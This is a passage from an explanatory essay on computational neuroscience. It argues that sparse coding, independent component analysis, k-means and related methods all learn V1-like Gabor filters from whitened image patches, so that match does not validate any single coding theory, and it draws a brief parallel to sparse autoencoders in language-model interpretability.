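# Why learning Gabor-like filters does not validate any one coding theory

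## Gabor filters, visual neurons and the claim made for sparse coding

A Gabor filter is a sine wave multiplied by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) envelope, which looks like a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades towards its borders. When applied to a photograph, it gives a large output where there is an edge or bar of the right width and tilt. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, respond to edges in much the same way, so neuroscientists use Gabor filters to describe them.

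Many machine learning methods also learn Gabor-like filters when trained only on photographs, with no information about neurons and no instruction to look for edges. A coding theory is a claim about what goal a sensory code serves. Because methods with quite different goals learn much the same filters, learning them does not validate any one coding theory. In the 1990s, however, a model that learned the filters found in V1 seemed to support the theory it was built on, and so to offer a way to find out what V1 is for. The best-known case is sparse coding, which represents each image as a sum of a few elements drawn from a large learned dictionary. A similar inference is now common in research on AI language models, where researchers train networks called sparse autoencoders on a model's internal activity and treat readable results as a sign that they have recovered what the model computes.

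### Simple cells and complex cells

Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered the edge-detecting neurons by accident. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recounted how they spent their first weeks in 1958 projecting small spots onto the retinas of anaesthetized cats, with almost no response from the cortex. Then one cell fired "like a machine gun" while they were sliding a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow of the glass's edge on the retina, not to the dot, and only when the shadow was within a narrow range of orientations.

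*Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where stimulation can influence the cell's firing. In modelling work, the term usually means a map of that influence, drawn as a small image that is bright where light raises the firing rate and dark where light lowers it. For a unit in a computer model, the image shows the unit's weights or its measured responses to spots.

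In the retina these maps are round, with a centre of one sign and a surrounding ring of the other. In the cortex Hubel and Wiesel found cells whose maps had straight, parallel boundaries, which they called simple cells. The effects of light on two parts of an excitatory region add up, light on an inhibitory region cancels them, and diffuse light over the whole field has little or no effect. One can roughly predict the response to a new shape from the map. Tilting a well-placed slit of light by more than 5 or 10 degrees usually abolished the response or greatly weakened it. Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of 303 cells as simple, but they had studied 117 of these mainly with moving stimuli and acknowledged that some might prove complex on closer study.

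The other 70 were complex cells, whose receptive fields could not be usefully mapped with small spots. A complex cell also has a preferred orientation, but it responds to a line at that orientation almost anywhere in its receptive field. Hubel suggested that each complex cell collects input from many simple cells with the same preferred orientation and slightly different positions.

Most of the models discussed below are models of simple cells, in large part because simple cells are mathematically convenient. To a first approximation, a simple cell is a linear filter whose response is the sum of the pixel brightnesses, each multiplied by the weight at that point of the map.

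### The Gabor function

The usual formula for a simple cell's map is the two-dimensional Gabor function. In the form used by Loxley (2013), in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, with some symbols changed, it reads

$$G(x,y) = A \exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{u^2}{\sigma_u^2} + \frac{v^2}{\sigma_v^2}\right)\right]\cos(kv + \psi)$$

where *u* and *v* are the pixel coordinates after shifting the origin to the centre of the filter and rotating the axes:

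$$u = (x-x_0)\cos\theta - (y-y_0)\sin\theta, \qquad v = (x-x_0)\sin\theta + (y-y_0)\cos\theta$$

The exponential is the envelope and the cosine makes the stripes, which run parallel to the *u* axis. There are eight adjustable numbers.

| Parameter | What it sets in the filter | What it describes in a simple cell |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | overall strength | size of the response |
| $x_0, y_0$ | centre of the envelope | position of the receptive field |
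| $\sigma_u, \sigma_v$ | length and width of the envelope | extent of the receptive field along and across the stripes |
| $\theta$ | rotation | preferred orientation |
| $k$ | closeness of the stripes (wavelength $2\pi/\lvert k\rvert$) | preferred spatial frequency |
| $\psi$ | position of the stripes under the envelope | symmetry of the field |

The last parameter, the phase $\psi$, determines whether the filter responds best to a bar or an edge. At $\psi = 0$, the filter has a bright stripe in the middle and a dark one on each side. At $\psi = \pi/2$, a dark stripe and a bright stripe meet at the centre line.

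Gabor functions fit real cells well. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, showed macaque monkeys rapid sequences of gratings with random orientations, frequencies and phases, and reconstructed each cell's receptive field from the correlation between its spikes and the gratings. He discarded 37 of 107 measurements because the eye might have moved, which left 70 simple cells. Gabor functions gave a reasonable summary of the shapes of their receptive fields, which ranged from several long stripes to little more than a round blob. A Gabor function can also approximate a blob if its envelope is narrow compared with its wavelength.

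A good fit does not make the Gabor function the only correct description. Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative*, calls it the most commonly used model in the field but prefers derivatives of Gaussians, which he derives from symmetry requirements. These also have a few parallel stripes under a smooth envelope. "Gabor-like" usually means only that a filter is confined to a small region, has an orientation and responds to a limited band of spatial frequencies, and many functions fit that description.

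### The standard experiment and the whitening step

The experiment that connects these cells to a coding theory has changed little in thirty years. A researcher cuts thousands of square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, at random from photographs, so that each patch is a list of 256 numbers. After preprocessing, a model with random initial weights learns from the patches under an objective that expresses the coding theory. Each unit ends up with 256 weights, one per pixel, which the researcher draws as a grey image and compares with maps from V1. Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, call a successful match an "existence proof", which suggests that the theory *may* be one of the principles behind the simple-cell code.

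The preprocessing nearly always includes whitening, a linear transform after which the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Two pixels are enough to see what it does. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the brightnesses of neighbouring pixels, measured from their average, each with variance 1. Neighbours in a photograph tend to look alike, so let their correlation be 0.9. Now replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. These two new quantities are uncorrelated, but the sum has variance 1.9 and the difference only 0.1. Dividing each by its standard deviation brings both variances to 1. Translated back into pixels, the result is

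$$z_1 = 1.94\,x_1 - 1.22\,x_2, \qquad z_2 = 1.94\,x_2 - 1.22\,x_1$$

Each whitened pixel is its original brightness minus a share of its neighbour's. A uniform pair (1, 1) shrinks to about (0.7, 0.7), while an edge (1, −1) grows to about (3.2, −3.2). The preprocessing therefore makes contrast between neighbours more than four times as prominent relative to shared brightness before the model has learned anything.

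In a photograph, the broad, slow variations in brightness (the low spatial frequencies) carry most of the variance, so squared error on raw photographs mostly measures whether a model gets those frequencies right. Olshausen and Field were going to score their model by squared error, so in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) they first amplified each frequency in proportion to the frequency itself. They also cut off the very highest frequencies to remove artefacts of the square pixel grid.

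Whitening also removes pairwise correlations, and describing edges takes more than those. In a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) took a picture of squiggly lines, collected the joint statistics of every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart, and generated a new picture from those statistics. The new picture had no lines, but the lines came back when they used the statistics of whole 3-by-3 blocks instead. Any structure that a model finds in whitened patches must be of this higher-order kind.

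The whitening step may not closely resemble biology. The retina does filter out low spatial frequencies, which people often cite to justify the step, but Willmore and colleagues note that real retinal cells filter with a gentler slope than the whitening filter and do not seem to whiten the image fully.

### The sparse coding objective

Sparse coding treats an image patch $I(x,y)$ as a weighted sum of basis functions $\phi_i(x,y)$, the elements of the dictionary. The weights $a_i$, called coefficients, change from patch to patch; the dictionary stays the same. Olshausen and Field looked for the dictionary and coefficients that minimize

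$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and the model's version of it. The second is the sparseness penalty, in which $S$ is a function that penalizes activity, $\sigma$ is a scaling constant, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the model gives up for a sparser code. Olshausen and Field tried $|x|$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $-e^{-x^2}$ for $S$ and got qualitatively similar results with all three.

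Such a penalty favours few active units because, for the same total squared activity, it is smaller when the activity is concentrated in fewer units. For example, one code might have coefficients of 1 and 0, and another might have two coefficients of 0.71. With $S = |x|$ and $\sigma = 1$, the penalty is 1 for the first code and 1.41 for the second. With $S = \log(1+x^2)$, the penalties are 0.69 and 0.81. Over many patches, each coefficient comes to have a heavy-tailed distribution, with more values near zero and more extreme values than a Gaussian of the same variance.

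Learning alternates between two steps. First, with the dictionary fixed, the coefficients for a patch settle to the values that minimize $E$. Where basis functions overlap, the penalty keeps the ones that best describe the patch active. Then each basis function moves a little towards what the reconstruction missed, in proportion to its coefficient. Shrinking all the coefficients and enlarging all the basis functions to compensate would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Olshausen and Field kept adjusting the size of each basis function to hold the variance of its coefficient steady.

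A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained for the same combination of accuracy and sparseness as sparse coding. Its encoder multiplies the input $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and sets negative values to zero, which gives the activities $h_i$ of the hidden units. Its decoder has one learned vector for each hidden unit and reconstructs the input as $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the sum of these vectors weighted by the activities. In the basic version, training minimizes $\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i$; other versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activities. The decoder's vectors correspond to the basis functions in sparse coding, and the hidden units, known as latents or features, correspond to the coefficients. Sparse coding finds its coefficients by solving a small optimization problem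 for every input, while an SAE computes its latents in a single pass, which makes it fast enough to run on millions of activity vectors from a language model.

### What Olshausen and Field showed in 1996

Olshausen and Field began from three properties that physiologists had established for simple cells. The cells' receptive fields are *localized* (confined to a small part of the visual field), *oriented* (elongated along one direction) and *bandpass* (responding mainly to stripes within a limited range of widths). Earlier attempts to learn such fields from photographs had failed to produce a set that had all three properties and could represent any image patch. Principal components analysis, the obvious candidate, gave patterns that spread across the whole patch.

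Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16 patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The functions started from random values and stabilized after about 400,000 patches. The vast majority were localized, oriented and selective for scale; those that were not localized were tuned to low frequencies. A basis function describes what a unit contributes to the reconstruction, whereas physiologists measure what a cell responds to, so Olshausen and Field also tested the trained units with single spots, as one would test a neuron. The resulting receptive fields looked very similar to the basis functions.

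The learned functions matched simple cells fairly well. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), against roughly 1.5 for simple cells, and they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, against a ratio of about 2 in the cortex. Training also made the code sparser, raising the kurtosis of the coefficients, a measure of how heavy the tails are, from 7.0 to 20. The starting value of 7.0 came from a dictionary of random patterns. As Olshausen and Field noted, the sparseness penalty produces heavy tails by itself, so heavy-tailed coefficients are weak evidence that a dictionary has captured anything.

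Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on three kinds of artificial image, composed of a few bright pixels, a few full-width gratings or a few Gabor functions. Each time, it recovered the components. The Gabor-like shapes it learns from photographs therefore depend on the photographs as well as on the objective. Olshausen and Field said that the result "should not come as a surprise", since natural images contain localized, oriented structure.

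### Sufficiency, and the stronger claim about V1

Olshausen and Field set out to test whether a coding strategy that maximizes sparseness is "sufficient to account for" the three properties. They concluded that two objectives together, preserving information and being sparse, were enough to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. This conclusion is a conditional statement that if a linear code for natural images has these objectives, its filters will look like simple cells. The experiment establishes the conditional about as well as an experiment can, but it leaves open whether other objectives would do the same. Olshausen and Field said that a number of related algorithms seemed to have the potential to arrive at similar results.

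Sparse coding can produce Gabor-like filters in a computer even if V1 does not use a sparse code. Whether V1 uses one depends on how many of its neurons are active when an animal looks at something, or how rarely each one fires. Simple cells might have Gabor-like receptive fields for some other reason.

The two claims were treated as one early on. In the companion paper, Olshausen and Field wrote that their result, along with replications by others who had imposed sparseness, gave "a compelling functional explanation" of simple-cell receptive fields. They were more guarded the next year, when they used the title of their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), to pose V1's use of the strategy as a question. Later authors have often been less careful. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* opens by stating that much evidence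 suggests V1 forms sparse representations, and its first example is that sparse coding models learn the receptive fields of simple cells. That result is evidence about the models, and it bears on the cortex only if there is some reason to think that a cortex that served another goal would have had different receptive fields.

Recordings of neural activity are more relevant evidence. The same paper cites measurements in which V1 neurons fired at low rates during videos of natural scenes, with distributions sharply peaked near zero, and acknowledges contrary observations. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, imaged large numbers of V1 neurons at once in awake monkeys viewing natural images and concluded that the population codes were "super-sparse". However, *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and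 Spiking Neurons* mentions reports of dense activity in cortex and adds that there is no obvious absolute standard for calling a cortex sparse. Even clear evidence of sparse firing would support only the sparsity part of the objective, and Willmore and colleagues doubt the other part, reconstruction. The learning rule compares the input with its reconstruction, and they find it hard to see where the brain would get a faithful copy of the input for this comparison. They also doubt the premise, since reconstruction may not be a goal of vision at all.

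Settling whether V1 is sparse requires measuring its activity. The shapes of its receptive fields were supposed to provide additional, independent support, but how much they provide depends on what else produces those shapes. *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke, 2013) compared the standard model, in which image components add up, with one in which nearer components hide those behind them. Many of the learned fields were Gabor-like in both models, although the second model's code was much sparser. Both models use sparseness, but Olshausen and Field guessed in 1996 that one could replace it with another goal, statistical independence, and get similar filters. If they were right, and if goals further from sparseness also work, it is unclear what the match with V1 supports.

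## Independent component analysis, clustering and other methods that learn the same filters

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, trained filters on photographs to produce outputs that were as statistically independent as possible, and most of the filters became localized, oriented edge detectors. They started from a different coding theory, which the neuroscientist Horace Barlow had proposed. An edge makes many pixels change together, which Barlow called a "suspicious coincidence". He suggested that the visual cortex has edge detectors because it recodes images to remove this redundancy, making the activity of each cell as independent as possible of the activity of the others.

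### Independent component analysis on natural scenes

Independent component analysis (ICA) treats a patch, written as a list of pixel values $\mathbf{x}$, as a mixture of hidden sources, $\mathbf{x} = A\mathbf{s}$. The columns of $A$ are basis functions, as in sparse coding, and the sources $\mathbf{s}$ change from patch to patch. Bell and Sejnowski looked for a matrix $W$ of filters, one per row, whose outputs $\mathbf{u} = W\mathbf{x}$ would recover the sources, except for their order and scale. They used as many filters as pixels, so $W$ is the inverse of $A$. The outputs therefore determine the patch exactly, and the objective needs no term for reconstruction error.

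Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose $u_1$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $u_2 = u_1^2$. Their correlation is zero, yet $u_1$ determines $u_2$ completely. Whitening removes only correlation, and it doesn't determine a unique set of filters, because any rotation of whitened data is still white. Bell and Sejnowski compared three sets of filters that all give uncorrelated outputs. Principal components are stripes that cover the whole patch. Symmetric whitening filters are tiny, and each subtracts a pixel's surroundings from that pixel. The ICA filters are between these two in size.

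The standard measure of dependence is the mutual information,

$$I(\mathbf{u}) = \sum_i H(u_i) - H(\mathbf{u})$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero only if the outputs are independent. Bell and Sejnowski reduced it indirectly. They passed each output through the logistic function, $y_i = 1/(1+e^{-u_i})$, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and adjusted $W$ to make the joint entropy of the squeezed outputs as large as possible. For two outputs,

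$$H(y_1, y_2) = H(y_1) + H(y_2) - I(y_1, y_2)$$

so the joint entropy is greatest when each $y$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two share no information.

Using the logistic function builds a preference for sparse outputs into the method, although its stated goal is independence. A squeezed output can be evenly spread only if $u_i$ has the distribution whose cumulative curve is the logistic function, and that distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Bell and Sejnowski acknowledged that their method amounts to ICA with an added assumption that the components are heavy-tailed.

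Bell and Sejnowski took four photographs of trees, leaves and the like, cut out 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, and whitened them. Thirty passes through the patches gave 144 filters. One responded to average brightness. Most of the others were localized and oriented, and some of the finest-scale filters were small checkerboards. Training from random starting weights or on unwhitened patches gave qualitatively similar filters, though learning was much slower without whitening. The average kurtosis of the outputs was 10.04 for the ICA filters, against 3.74 for principal components and 4.5 for the symmetric whitening filters. When they plotted the outputs in pairs, only the ICA outputs had a joint distribution close to that of independent variables.

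The ICA filters matched V1 less closely than the filters Olshausen and Field had reported. Most were tuned to high spatial frequencies, whereas cortical cells' preferred frequencies span several octaves. Bell and Sejnowski explained that high-frequency filters are small, so it takes more of them to cover an image patch. Their basis functions also were not localized. But when they ran their algorithm on Olshausen's preprocessed images, the basis functions were localized Gabor patches at several scales, qualitatively similar to his. Part of the difference between the two results therefore came from the preprocessing rather than the coding theory.

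Bell and Sejnowski also compared the two methods theoretically. Sparse coding can have more basis functions than pixels, and it can ignore directions in which the patches vary little. Its matrix of basis functions generally has no inverse, so the corresponding filters are hard to identify. It also doesn't force its coefficients to be independent, or even uncorrelated. Bell and Sejnowski suggested that the results are similar anyway because both methods produce perhaps the sparsest possible outputs, "though by different means".

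They concluded that one can interpret the responses of simple cells as a form of redundancy reduction, as Barlow had conjectured, whether or not any biological system learns by a rule like ICA. A year earlier, Olshausen and Field had used much the same filters to argue for sparseness. The two theories are compatible but different, because outputs can be independent or sparse without being both. For example, the brightness levels of two unrelated lamps, each equally likely to be at any level, are independent but not sparse.

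Other versions of ICA give similar filters. *Measuring Streetscape Complexity Based on the Statistics of Local Contrast* used the FastICA algorithm to learn 255 filters from 100,000 patches, then summarized them by fitting Gabor functions. Bell and Sejnowski admitted that their learning rule might seem biologically implausible, since each weight change depends on feedback from other outputs. But in *Independent Component Analysis in Spiking Neurons*, a simulated spiking neuron that combined several forms of plasticity learned an oriented filter like those from ICA.

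### K-means on image patches

Sparse coding and ICA at least have related aims. K-means is a general-purpose method for sorting data into groups, and its users apply it to everything from customer records to gene expression. For image patches, it starts with a chosen number of centroids, each of which is an array of pixel values the size of a patch. A common way to begin is to use randomly chosen patches. The algorithm then assigns every patch in the training set to the nearest centroid, the one with the smallest sum of squared pixel differences. Next, it replaces each centroid with the average of the patches assigned to it. Some patches are now nearer to a different centroid than before, so the algorithm assigns them all again, averages again, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. As Coates (2012), in *Demystifying Unsupervised Feature Learning*, sets out, these two steps take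 turns to reduce a single quantity,

$$\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{d}_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf{d}_{c(i)}$ is the centroid to which patch $\mathbf{x}_i$ belongs.

K-means seems an unlikely way to get edge filters. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels often contains several things, such as a twig across one corner and some shading behind it. Sparse coding can describe the twig with one basis function and the shading with another, but K-means has to describe the whole patch with one centroid because it cannot add centroids together. Each centroid is also an average of hundreds or thousands of whole patches. Averaging edges in slightly different positions blurs them, so one would expect the centroids to look like smudged, typical patches.

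Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, ran k-means with 256 centroids on 400,000 image patches of 16 by 16 pixels. When they only subtracted each patch's average brightness and evened out the contrast, most of the centroids were broad, low-frequency patterns. Whitening the patches as well made the centroids Gabor-like, with various orientations, frequencies and positions. It also produced small checkerboards, which they thought might be an artefact of the whitening.

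Whitening makes less difference to sparse coding. Mairal and his co-authors found that on patches with only the average brightness removed, sparse coding already learned some localized Gabor-like elements along with low-frequency ones. After whitening, it learned only Gabor-like ones. Not every method of breaking patches into parts produces edges, however. Non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative elements or coefficients, finds interpretable parts in pictures of faces, but Mairal and his co-authors report that it finds nothing interpretable in natural image patches.

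K-means is closely related to sparse coding. Coates describes a variant, spherical k-means, in which every centroid has length 1 and the algorithm can scale it or reverse its sign to fit a patch. This is the same problem as sparse coding with a limit of one active element per patch. Ordinary k-means lacks the scaling, but it also describes each patch with a single element, which makes it an extreme case of a sparse code. Nobody designed k-means as a theory of vision, and it would make a poor one, because a simple cell's response varies with the light in its receptive field, whereas a k-means unit is only on or off, depending on whether its centroid is the nearest to the patch.

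### K-means as a source of features for classification

A theory of coding might still gain support if its filters proved more useful than those of a crude clustering method, as they ought to if sparse or independent codes capture something important about images. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) compared several ways of learning filters in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, although their purpose was to find out what makes image classifiers accurate. They trained sparse autoencoders, k-means and sparse restricted Boltzmann machines, which are two-layer networks that learn a probability distribution over their inputs, on unlabelled patches. They also tried Gaussian mixtures, a softer form of clustering, but these were too slow to train at full size.

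Clustering whitened patches produced sharply localized centroids that were very similar to the filters from the other methods. Coates and his co-authors then applied each set of filters at every position in an image, added up the responses within each quarter of the image, and trained a linear classifier on the totals. They tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and NORB, a set of photographs of toys.

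They used the k-means centroids in two ways. In the "hard" version, the feature for the nearest centroid is 1 and all the others are 0. In the "triangle" version, the feature for centroid $k$ is

$$f_k(\mathbf{x}) = \max\{0,\ \mu - z_k\}$$

where $z_k$ is the distance from the patch to the centroid and $\mu$ is the average distance to all the centroids. About half of the features are then active for any patch, each to a different degree.

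| Source of the features | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on NORB |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| Sparse restricted Boltzmann machine | 72.4% | 96.2% |
| K-means, hard | 68.6% | 96.9% |
| K-means, triangle | 77.9% | 97.0% |
| K-means, triangle, 4,000 features | 79.6% | 97.2% |

All the rows except the last are for 1,600 features. The best k-means results beat every published result on both sets at the time. Later classifiers have done much better, but in 2011 it was surprising that the simplest method, with no sparseness penalty to tune, came first.

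K-means led on CIFAR-10 because of how the classifier used the centroids. The hard and triangle versions differ only in how they turn distances into features, yet their scores differed by more than nine percentage points. The hard version, which gives the sparsest possible code, came last. On NORB, the methods with 1,600 features were all within one point of each other. Coates and colleagues attributed most of the performance to the number of features and the dense sampling of each image, rather than to the learning algorithm. They left out sparse coding and ICA, so the comparison does not rank those methods, but it gave no sign that filters from a method with a theory behind it would be more useful.

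Clustering has also learned features more complex than edges. In *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Karpathy and Ng (2012) combined k-means with a second clustering algorithm to learn 150,000 features from tens of millions of unlabelled images. They found that some of the features were sensitive to human faces.

### Why k-means can recover independent components

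Vinnikov and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *K-means recovers ICA filters when independent components are sparse*, set out to explain why k-means succeeded in these experiments. They showed that k-means and similar clustering algorithms can recover either the mixing matrix $A$ of ICA or its inverse, the filters $W$. The result requires the data to be a linear mixture of sparse, independent components, and to be whitened first.

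For example, two independent sources might each be zero 90% of the time and otherwise equal to 3.16 or −3.16, so that each has variance 1. If one is plotted against the other, 81% of the points lie at the origin, because both sources are zero. Another 18% lie on the axes, 3.16 from the origin, because exactly one source is active. The remaining 1%, where both are active, lie at the corners of a square.

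K-means with five centroids has a very good solution that places one centroid at the origin and one next to each of the four groups of points on the axes. The only errors come from the corners, and the average squared error is about 0.09, out of a total variance of 2. Each of the four outer centroids points almost exactly along one of the sources, in its positive or negative direction.

The algorithm receives only mixtures of the sources. Mixing stretches and skews the plot, but whitening undoes this, leaving the original plot rotated by an unknown angle. K-means works with distances, which rotation does not change, so the centroids rotate with the data and still end up next to the four groups. Without whitening, the plot could be so elongated that the best solution would be to spread the centroids along its length. If the sources were Gaussian, the whitened data would form a round cloud,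 and the centroids could settle at any angle.

People who separate mixed signals, such as the heartbeats of a mother and a fetus, have used the same fact. When only one source is active, plotting one whitened mixture against another gives a straight line, as *Extraction of Uncorrelated Sparse Sources from Signal Mixtures using a Clustering Method* (2018) describes. Clustering can find these lines, and *Comparison of Clustering Methods for Extraction of Uncorrelated Sparse Sources* (2021) lists k-means among the algorithms used to do so.

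K-means groups image patches dominated by the same strong component, such as an edge at one place and angle. The rest differs from patch to patch, so it mostly cancels in the average, leaving the edge. Real patches fit the theorem's assumptions only roughly. Their components are seldom exactly zero, and Bell and Sejnowski had already warned that a given set of data may have no truly independent components. The theorem makes it unsurprising that k-means and ICA learn similar filters from photographs, but it does not guarantee this.

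### Five algorithms compared with the same cells

Two sets of filters that look alike may still differ in how closely they match V1. For example, sparse coding might get the proportions of the receptive fields right while k-means does not. In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, Saxe, Bhand and colleagues (2011) compared V1 receptive fields with the filters learned by five algorithms: sparse coding, ICA, k-means, sparse autoencoders and restricted Boltzmann machines.

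All five algorithms learned from whitened patches of the same ten outdoor photographs. Saxe and his co-authors tried a large grid of settings for each algorithm, with several random starts and samples of patches at each point. They trained about 60,000 models, including models of hearing and touch, and for each algorithm reported the settings that best fitted the physiological data. Because some of so many models might have fitted by luck, they also took the settings that worked best for one sense and tested them on the other two. The fits were slightly worse, but the same properties fitted well or badly as before.

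For vision, they compared the models with recordings from simple cells in macaque V1 on five properties:

- the range of spatial frequencies to which a cell responds
- the range of orientations to which it responds
- the length of its receptive field
- the ratio of length to width
- the spatial frequency it prefers

The distributions of the first four broadly matched the recordings for all five algorithms, but the distribution of preferred spatial frequency did not match for any of them.

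Saxe and his co-authors then compared the shapes of the receptive fields with those of the macaque cells that Ringach had measured. They fitted a Gabor function to each filter and calculated two numbers, $n_x$ and $n_y$. In the notation used for the Gabor function above, with $f = \lvert k\rvert/2\pi$ for the number of stripe cycles per pixel, these are

$$n_x = \sigma_v f, \qquad n_y = \sigma_u f$$

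The first is the width of the envelope across the stripes, measured in wavelengths, and it determines how many stripes are visible. The second is the length of the envelope along the stripes in the same units. Because both are ratios, they describe shape regardless of size, so a filter measured in pixels can be compared with a cell measured in degrees of visual angle.

In a filter with a bright stripe in the middle, the darkest part of the next stripe is half a wavelength from the centre. If $n_x = 0.5$, that distance is one standard deviation of the envelope, which is still at 61% of its peak there, so the dark stripes are clearly visible. If $n_x = 0.1$, the distance is five standard deviations, and the envelope has fallen to a few millionths of its peak, so only the central bright region is left. When $n_y$ is small as well, the filter is a blob with little or no preference for orientation.

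The learned filters fell within the range of the real cells but varied less in shape. None of the five algorithms produced the blob-shaped filters that appear near the origin in a plot of $n_x$ against $n_y$. Ringach had already found that ICA and sparse coding did not produce them.

All five models missed the same cells and the same property, so their errors do not favor any one of them. If only sparse coding had produced the blobs, that would have been a reason to prefer it. The models' shared preprocessing could be partly responsible for the errors, and Saxe and colleagues acknowledged that plain whitening does not adequately capture the processing between the eye and the cortex.

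#### Simulated goggles

A model might fit normal cells only because its settings were chosen to fit them. A harder test is to change what the animal sees and check whether the model changes in the same way as the cells. In an experiment by Tanaka and colleagues, three-week-old kittens wore goggles that severely restricted the orientations they could see. Later, far more cells than normal in their visual cortex were tuned to the orientation that the goggles let through.

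Saxe and his co-authors imitated the goggles by using a Fourier transform to split each photograph into gratings, keeping only those at the goggle orientation, and slightly blurring the result. Since the kittens also spent some time without goggles, the training set mixed altered and normal patches, and the proportion was one more adjustable setting. All five algorithms learned too many filters at the goggle orientation, as the kittens' cortex had. Hsu and Dayan had earlier obtained a similar result with a close relative of ICA.

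The experiment could hardly have come out otherwise, because a method that learns edges from its training images will learn more edges at one orientation if the images contain more of them. The result is some evidence that V1 adapts to its input during an animal's life, and a model with fixed, built-in filters would fail the test. But it does not help us choose among methods that all learn from images.

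As with vision, the five algorithms gave qualitatively the same results for sound and touch. Trained on speech and natural sounds, all five reproduced several properties of cells in the auditory cortex, but none correctly reproduced the cells' response to changes over time. For touch, volunteers in latex gloves grasped objects dusted with white powder, and photographs of the gloves showed where contact had occurred. From 1,248 such grasps, the algorithms learned receptive fields confined to single fingers, like those in the touch area of the monkey cortex. When the researchers fused two fingers of the glove, all five learned fields that spanned both, as had happened in monkeys after surgery that joined two fingers.

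#### What the five have in common

The agreement is less surprising given how Saxe and his co-authors chose the algorithms. They wanted a range of approaches, but they included only algorithms that learn a sparse representation and that earlier work had shown to produce Gabor-like filters. The comparison also showed that the five agree beyond the filters themselves, on the finer measurements, on the effects of altered experience, and on what they get wrong.

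Fitting the settings to the recordings also meant, as Saxe and his co-authors pointed out, that they could not judge how efficient the resulting codes were. They asked whether one learning algorithm could serve several senses, and an algorithm might reproduce the receptive fields of adult animals without producing an efficient code.

They attributed the similar results to the fact that all five algorithms look for a sparse representation that preserves information about the input. A defender of sparse coding can reasonably reply that the comparisons don't count against sparseness itself, because they included no method without it. Bell and Sejnowski's version of ICA assumes heavy-tailed components, k-means allows one active element per patch, and the theorem that connects the two holds when the components are sparse. The comparisons do count against the claim that the filters of V1 are evidence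 for Olshausen and Field's model over these alternatives.

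## Why these methods agree: a shared learning rule and the statistics of edges

Sparse coding and ICA have different goals, but their algorithms update weights in nearly the same way. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, derived this shared learning rule and showed that on whitened photographs it produces edge filters in a wide range of models. The rule moves the weights toward filters whose outputs have heavy tails, and in photographs those filters are small edge detectors.

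### The effective nonlinearity

Hebbian learning strengthens a connection between two neurons when both are active together. Take a single model neuron whose inputs $\mathbf{x}$ are the pixels of a whitened patch and whose weights are $\mathbf{w}$. It adds up its weighted inputs, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, and fires at a rate

$$y = g(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

where the curve $g$ describes how the firing rate depends on the total input. After each patch, every weight changes in proportion to its own input multiplied by some function $h$ of the firing rate. Substituting the first formula into this rule gives

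$$\Delta\mathbf{w} \propto \mathbf{x}\,h(y) = \mathbf{x}\,h(g(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})) = \mathbf{x}\,f(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

Brito and Gerstner call the combined function $f$ the effective Hebbian nonlinearity. Learning depends on $g$ and $h$ only through $f$, so a neuron with a curved response and a linear plasticity rule can learn the same filter as one with a linear response and a curved plasticity rule.

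As a biological example, Brito and Gerstner combined a detailed model of how cortical neurons fire with a plasticity rule fitted to recordings from visual cortex. Below an input current of 0.08 nanoamperes, the neuron is silent and its connections don't change. Between 0.08 and 0.23 nanoamperes, the active connections weaken, and above 0.23 they strengthen. Brito and Gerstner call this shape a quadratic rectifier.

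The rule also solves an optimization problem. Let $F$ be the integral of $f$,

$$F(u) = \int_0^u f(s)\,ds$$

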